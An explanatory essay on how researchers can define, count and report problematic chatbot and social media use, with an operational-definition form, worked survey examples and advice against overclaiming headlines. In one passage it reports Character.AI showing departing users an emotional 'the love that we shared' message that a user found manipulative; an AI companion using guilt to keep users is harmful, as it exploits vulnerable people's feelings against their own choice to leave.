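In early 2026, a series of trials over social media opened in Los Angeles. Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* quotes a report that the trials involved about 1,600 plaintiffs, including more than 350 families and 250 school districts. They alleged that platforms run by Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube hook young people, who then develop depression, eating disorders and other problems. Their lawyers compared social media to cigarettes.

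Social media addiction isn't a recognised clinical addiction, as Techdirt points out, but a plaintiff who claims that a company designed its product carelessly could win without that diagnosis. She has to show that the design caused her harm, which can be depression or an eating disorder, both of which doctors recognise. A plaintiff who was addicted could still lose if she couldn't show this.

The word still matters because it suggests how the harm came about and who is responsible. A company can argue that a girl chose to keep scrolling if she could have stopped whenever she liked, but that argument is weaker if she repeatedly tried to stop and failed. Evidence of impaired control is therefore relevant even without a diagnosis, and much more relevant than evidence that she used the app for many hours.

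In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so the threshold is just over 50%. By the rule above, this makes sense if wrongly holding a company liable is about as bad as wrongly letting it off. A doctor offering advice can reasonably act on less evidence than a court should accept.

### Laws that define the product, not the user

Some laws call a feed "addictive" whether or not anyone is addicted to it. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a child an "addictive feed". Broadly, the laws define this as a feed that selects or ranks other people's posts using information about the user or the user's device. A feed that only shows the latest posts from accounts the child follows would generally not count.

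Under this definition, a personalised feed is addictive even for a child who looks at it for five minutes a day and stops without difficulty. It would be absurd to diagnose that child with an addiction, but a rule about products can reasonably cover such cases, much as a speed limit applies to drivers who would never crash. The law's supporters don't have to prove that any particular child is ill, but they do need evidence that personalised feeds cause enough harm to justify restricting them, and calling the feeds addictive doesn't provide it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different feeds and comparing their sleep and how often they exceed limits they have set themselves.

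Rules for chatbots can use time as a trigger instead. A California law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use. Hours of use are a poor test of addiction, but a reminder takes seconds to read, so the threshold for showing one can be very low. The main weakness of a time trigger, which Milton and colleagues' survey pointed to, is that a teenager who opens the app often but briefly might never see a reminder.

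Stronger measures can harm the people they are meant to protect. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Namvarpour and colleagues describe public reports of confusion and distress among teenagers who lost access, and expert warnings that a sudden end could harm those who relied on the app for daily support. Teenagers who had used open-ended chat harmlessly to write stories lost it too. The researchers prefer designs that make it easier to leave, such as by giving conversations natural stopping points and letting users save them.

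Character.AI showed users who tried to delete their accounts a message saying they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". One user quoted by Shen and colleagues found this manipulative. The company could test whether the message does harm by randomly showing some departing users this message and others a plain request for confirmation, then asking everyone a month later whether they were glad they had left or stayed. If the emotional message kept more people on the app and many of them regretted staying, the company should remove it, even if none of them were addicted.

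## Writing a definition that leaves harmless heavy use out

A study that counts people with a problem needs a rule for deciding who has one, whereas a law can label a product "addictive" without anyone examining its users. The rule has to be an operational definition, specific enough that two researchers who apply it to the same person reach the same answer. It also has to exclude harmless heavy users like the contented programmer.

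### A form to fill in before collecting data

Researchers can write such a definition by filling in seven fields:

1. **The claim.** Name one claim, such as problematic use or overreliance. A study that makes two claims needs two forms.
2. **The product and the purpose of use.** "AI" is too broad, because someone may have lost control of late-night role-play while using the same chatbot harmlessly at work.
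3. **Evidence of impaired control.** Ask about events. The screening tool by Balhara and colleagues asks how often people have "experienced impaired control", which leaves them to decide what that means. It is better to ask when they last tried to use the chatbot less, what they did and how long it lasted. With a child, *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* also advises finding out whether the child really can't control the behaviour or is making a choice that makes sense to them.
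4. **Evidence of impairment from a source other than the scale.** This could be attendance records, a sleep tracker or someone who knows the person. Someone who feels guilty about their use may exaggerate both their lack of control and the harm.
5. **Duration.** Say how long the problem must last. A second interview some months later is more reliable than asking people to remember.
6. **Exclusions.** Leave out use that work or study requires, use that another condition explains better, and a passing phase. The last two are adapted from Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues.
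7. **What would show the definition wrong.** If no result could do so, the definition isn't testable.

The list leaves out amount of use, which researchers should record as a separate variable and never as a symptom. If long hours raise a person's problem score, heavy users will score higher by definition, and researchers can't use the score to test whether heavy use goes with harm. In *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 1,872 students used AI, to separate ordinary use from use that students couldn't regulate, but their eight-item problem scale still covered excessive time spent on AI.

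The table fills in the form twice. Overreliance involves no loss of control, so two of the fields change.

| Field | Problematic chatbot use | Overreliance at work |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A student can't regulate their chatbot use, and it seriously interferes with their life | An analyst accepts wrong figures from a chatbot that they should have checked |
| Product and purpose | Any chatbot, with each purpose recorded separately | A general chatbot, for looking up sales figures for client reports |
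| Impaired control | At least three serious attempts to limit use in the past six months, all unsuccessful | Not required. Instead, the analyst passes on a wrong figure although a check was possible and worth the time |
| Impairment | Records or another person confirm serious damage to studies, work, health, relationships or self-care | Not required. Researchers compare the report with the companies' accounts and record any losses separately |
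| Duration | Both problems are still there six months later | One report is enough for a single case; a habit means at least three reports out of ten |
| Exclusions | A course requires the use; another condition explains it better; the student is in a crisis that is already passing | The employer forbids changing the chatbot's figures; the best available source had the same error; for a habit, the analyst is in their first weeks with the tool |
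| What would show it wrong | A year later, students who met the definition are doing no worse than equally heavy users who did not | The analysts pass on just as many wrong figures from other sources |
| Amount of use (separate) | Hours a day, from the chatbot's records | Questions asked per week |

The last test of overreliance rules out general carelessness. If an analyst copies errors from a colleague's spreadsheet as readily as from an AI, calling the problem "overreliance on AI" would misidentify the cause.

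The thresholds of three attempts and six months are judgements, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. ICD-11 normally requires 12 months for gaming disorder, but problematic use is a research label, so a shorter period is defensible. Researchers should report how many people would qualify under two or three other sets of thresholds.

Like Wakefield's account of disorder, the first definition requires harm as well as a failure of control. It would therefore exclude someone like the influencer in *The Harmful Dysfunction Analysis applied to the concept of behavioral addiction* (Amendola, Hengartner and Wakefield, 2025), who finds it hard to limit her time on social media but sleeps well, stays active and keeps her friends.

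The four invented users come out as follows:

- **The contented programmer** does not meet the first definition.
- **The analyst** meets the second definition if a check that was worth the time would have revealed the wrong figures.
- **The student who failed her exam** fits neither definition and needs a separate form for instrumental dependence.
- **The man with the nightly role-play** can't be classified until an interview fills in the fields for impaired control, duration and exclusions.

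### One survey, five percentages

Suppose researchers use the first definition in a survey of 1,000 students. To save time, they start with the heavy users, who use chatbots for more than three hours a day, and then apply the definition's requirements one by one.

| Requirement | Students left | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 300 | 30% |
| Repeatedly failed to cut down | 90 | 9% |
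| Confirmed impairment | 40 | 4% |
| Both problems lasted six months | 25 | 2.5% |
| No exclusion applies | 15 | 1.5% |

From the same data, the researchers could report a rate of 30% if they counted all heavy users, or 1.5% if they counted only people who met the full definition. The first approach would wrongly label 285 of the 300 heavy users as having a problem. Even among the 90 who had repeatedly failed to cut down, only one in six met the full definition.

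The 1.5% is uncertain. If the 1,000 were a random sample of students, the true share meeting this rule could plausibly be between 0.9% and 2.5%.

Real surveys vary in the same way. Amendola and colleagues applied four rules to the answers of 5,715 Swiss adolescents, who had answered nine yes-or-no questions about social media. The researchers classed three questions as signs of dysfunction (constant thoughts about social media, feeling bad without it, and failing to cut down) and three as signs of harm (neglecting other activities, regular arguments, and serious conflict with family). They put the questions about tolerance, lying and escaping bad feelings in neither group. The share counted as cases depended on the rule:

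- 33.2% had at least two of seven symptoms, the threshold for a substance use disorder.
- 22.2% had at least one sign of dysfunction and one of harm.
- 9% had at least five of the nine symptoms, the threshold proposed for Internet gaming disorder.
- 4.2% had at least two signs of dysfunction and two of harm.

The strictest rule is the closest to the form but is still looser in some ways. A keen teenager could show two signs of dysfunction by constantly thinking about social media and missing it when it was unavailable, without ever having tried to cut down. Arguments and family conflict could count as the harm, even if they arose mainly because a parent disliked phones. The form therefore requires failed attempts to cut down and outside evidence of impairment.

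### Whom the rule misses

The researchers in the invented survey made heavy use a requirement after all, because they started with heavy users. A student who spends only half an hour a night with a chatbot, but can't stop and is failing her course because of it, would never reach the second step.

*Discordance between self-report and clinical diagnosis of Internet gaming disorder in adolescents* (Jeong, Yim and colleagues, 2018) compared a questionnaire with clinical interviews of 273 Korean adolescents. The interviewers did not know how the adolescents had answered the questionnaire, which missed 20 of the 45 they diagnosed. Those 20 had reported playing for an average of 96 minutes on weekdays, compared with 215 minutes for the 25 it caught, but they were about as likely to have been suicidal in the past year (35% and 32%). A definition that required three hours' play a day would probably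 have excluded many of those 20.

Some of the 20 may have played more than they admitted. Four had given the same answer to every question on another gaming questionnaire, even where this made them contradict themselves. Korean schools also refer pupils for help if they score as high-risk, which gives pupils a reason to hide a problem.

The questionnaire also wrongly classified 22 of the 228 adolescents without a disorder as having one. These 22 reported playing about twice as long on weekdays as the other healthy adolescents (133 minutes versus 65), but they were not clearly more anxious.

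Researchers can correct for missed cases in the student survey without loosening the definition:

- **Lighter users.** The researchers should ask all 1,000 students about failed attempts. If three of the 700 lighter users meet every other requirement, the total rises from 15 to 18.
- **People who don't see the harm.** Some of the 210 heavy users who reported no repeated failures may never have tried to cut down. The researchers could interview a random 70 of them, check for impairment, and ask anyone who seems impaired to keep to a limit several times over the following months. If two of the 70 repeatedly fail and meet the other requirements, each represents three students, which adds about six cases.

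The estimate is now 24 students, or 2.4%. It is rough, because finding two cases among 70 people is consistent with anywhere from two to nearly 20 cases among the 210.

The definition deliberately leaves out a problem that other students have. A student who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day and is miserable whenever it is unavailable may be emotionally dependent on it, even though she has no trouble limiting her use. Widening the definition to include her would mix claims about emotional dependence with claims about difficulty limiting use, so the researchers should fill in a separate form for emotional dependence.

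The people removed at the last two steps may need help as well. Perhaps six of the ten students excluded at the end had depression that explained their use better. They don't count as cases of problematic chatbot use, but they still need treatment for depression. In the Swiss study, 302 adolescents met the five-symptom rule but not the strictest one. They averaged 20.2 on an 8-to-40 scale of complaints such as headaches and poor sleep, compared with 16.7 for the whole sample and 21.9 for those who met the strictest rule. The strictest rule therefore left out many adolescents who felt nearly as bad as those it kept, although social media may not have been the reason.

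A strict definition is useful for counting cases, but a college can use a looser one to decide whom to offer help, because wrongly including a student does less harm when the response is mild. The college could offer advice to all 90 students who had repeatedly failed to cut down, without telling any of them that they have a disorder.

### Checking the definition

Researchers should interview people who use the product before writing screening tools or surveys. *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* argues for this order because interviews can reveal what is distinctive about a behaviour. Once researchers have a definition, four checks can show whether it works.

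Researchers can test a definition by comparing cases with contented heavy users, nearly all of whom the definition should exclude. They can't select the contented users with the form's own questions, because those questions would automatically exclude anyone chosen for reporting no harm on them. They could instead recruit programmers, translators and others who use AI all day, and have a clinician confirm that these people are well.

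The group of contented users has to be large. If none of 100 contented users meets the definition, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%. That rate would produce about nine false alarms among the 285 heavy users in the student survey who were not cases, and the survey counted only 15 people as cases. If none of 300 contented users meets the definition, the upper limit falls to 1%, or about three of the 285.

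**Have two raters classify the same people separately.** Simple agreement is misleading when cases are rare. Suppose each rater finds 50 cases among 1,000 people, but only 25 are the same people. They agree about 95% of the 1,000, mostly because nearly everyone is healthy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters would agree 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Dagnino and colleagues had only slightly higher agreement (98%) when two of them screened 100 abstracts, but their kappa was 0.95 because chance agreement was much lower.

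Both raters have to use the same definition. Balhara and colleagues had two interviewers see each student but gave the interviewers different questionnaires, so their study can't show whether two people using the new tool would agree. Jeong and colleagues had only one interviewer assess each adolescent, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If raters often disagree about one field, such as whether depression explains the use better, the researchers should rewrite that field and test it on new people.

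**Researchers should compare the definition's results with clinical interviews.** As when setting a cut-off, clinicians should also interview some people who did not meet the definition, because many people with a psychiatric disorder screen negative, according to *Symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder in Youth*.

Interviews can also expose joke answers. *Mischievous responding in Internet Gaming Disorder research* describes two surveys that asked people whether they had played Semeron Online, a game that doesn't exist. In the second survey, 2.3% said yes, while 2.6% reported five or more symptoms of gaming disorder. We can't tell from these figures how many people were in both groups. But if 2.3% of the 1,000 students also gave false answers, that would be 23 students, more than the 15 cases.

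Researchers should fix the rules before seeing the data. Otherwise they could look at all five percentages in the student survey and then decide which requirements were essential. They can prevent this by preregistering the study and including the completed form in the published plan. In a *Registered Report*, a journal or review service also has experts examine the plan before the study goes ahead.

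Eben, Bőthe and colleagues (2023), in *The landscape of open science in behavioral addiction research*, recommend both, along with sharing data so others can check the results. They cite a review of 500 gambling studies in which about 35% were free to read, but no other open practice appeared in more than 15%. They also point out that researchers who preregister a study can still run unplanned analyses if they label them as unplanned.

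Amendola and colleagues followed this approach. According to Jones (2025), in *Applying Harmful Dysfunction Analysis to social media usage in adolescents*, their data already existed, so they had to certify that they had not looked at it before reviewers accepted the plan. They later found that they had no rule for classifying the migration status of 114 participants who were born abroad but had a parent born in Switzerland, and they reported how they handled these cases. In a comparison they labelled as unplanned, adolescents who met only the loosest rule had better mental health than those who also met a rule requiring dysfunction and harm. This supports their approach, but less strongly than a planned test would have.

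### Wording for a paper or a headline

The right wording depends on which steps the researchers completed. The table uses the invented survey, a check with 300 contented users, and an invented test of overreliance in which researchers planted 40 errors in a chatbot's answers.

| Overclaim | What the data support |
|---|---|
| "30% of students are addicted to AI" | "30% of students use chatbots for more than three hours a day" |
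| "One student in 11 can't stop using chatbots" | "9% of students are heavy users who say they have repeatedly failed to cut down" |
| "Chatbots are ruining students' lives" | "4% of students were heavy users who had failed to cut down and were struggling with study, work, health or relationships; we did not test whether chatbots were the cause" |
| "1.5% of students have chatbot addiction" | "1.5% of students met our definition of problematic chatbot use, which is not a diagnosis" |
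| "Our definition eliminates false alarms" | "None of the 300 contented heavy users we tested met our definition" |
| "Analysts trust AI blindly" | "Analysts passed on 12 of 40 planted errors that they had time to check" |

If the researchers also looked for missed cases, they should report both figures: 1.5% under the original procedure and about 2.4% after the correction.

The fifth overclaim resembles one in a draft of the Swiss study, which said that the new approach "eliminates" false positives. Veli-Matti Karhulahti commented on the draft and suggested "might eliminate", because there was no clinical evidence. He also asked for effects in real-world terms instead of "small" or "large". Readers learn more from the averages, 21.9 complaint points compared with 16.7, than from "a large effect", especially if the paper explains what the points mean.

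Even a careful summary can misstate what a number refers to. The Swiss study reports a 33.2% prevalence of problematic social media use and a second figure of 9%, both based on answers about social media. The 9% comes from applying the threshold for gaming disorder to those answers, but Jones gives it as the prevalence of gaming disorder. A paper can make this mistake less likely by naming the behaviour and the rule with each percentage.

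Some scales have no clinical cut-off, so they can't be used to report what percentage of people are dependent. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is one of these, so *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* treats its scores as a continuum. A paper using the scale can still report that one group scored higher than another.

Names for groups of users need the same care. Zhang and colleagues called 14.6% of their students "high-risk dysregulated users". Three of the six measures that defined the group were academic anxiety, sleep problems and psychological distress, which may have had nothing to do with AI. The researchers explain that the groups reflect mental health as well as AI use, but a journalist who saw only the name and the percentage could easily write that AI puts one student in seven at high risk. "Students with poorly controlled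 AI use and poor mental health" would be harder to misread.

An accurate headline doesn't have to be longer. "Three in ten students are heavy chatbot users" has the same number of words as "Three in ten students are addicted to AI".
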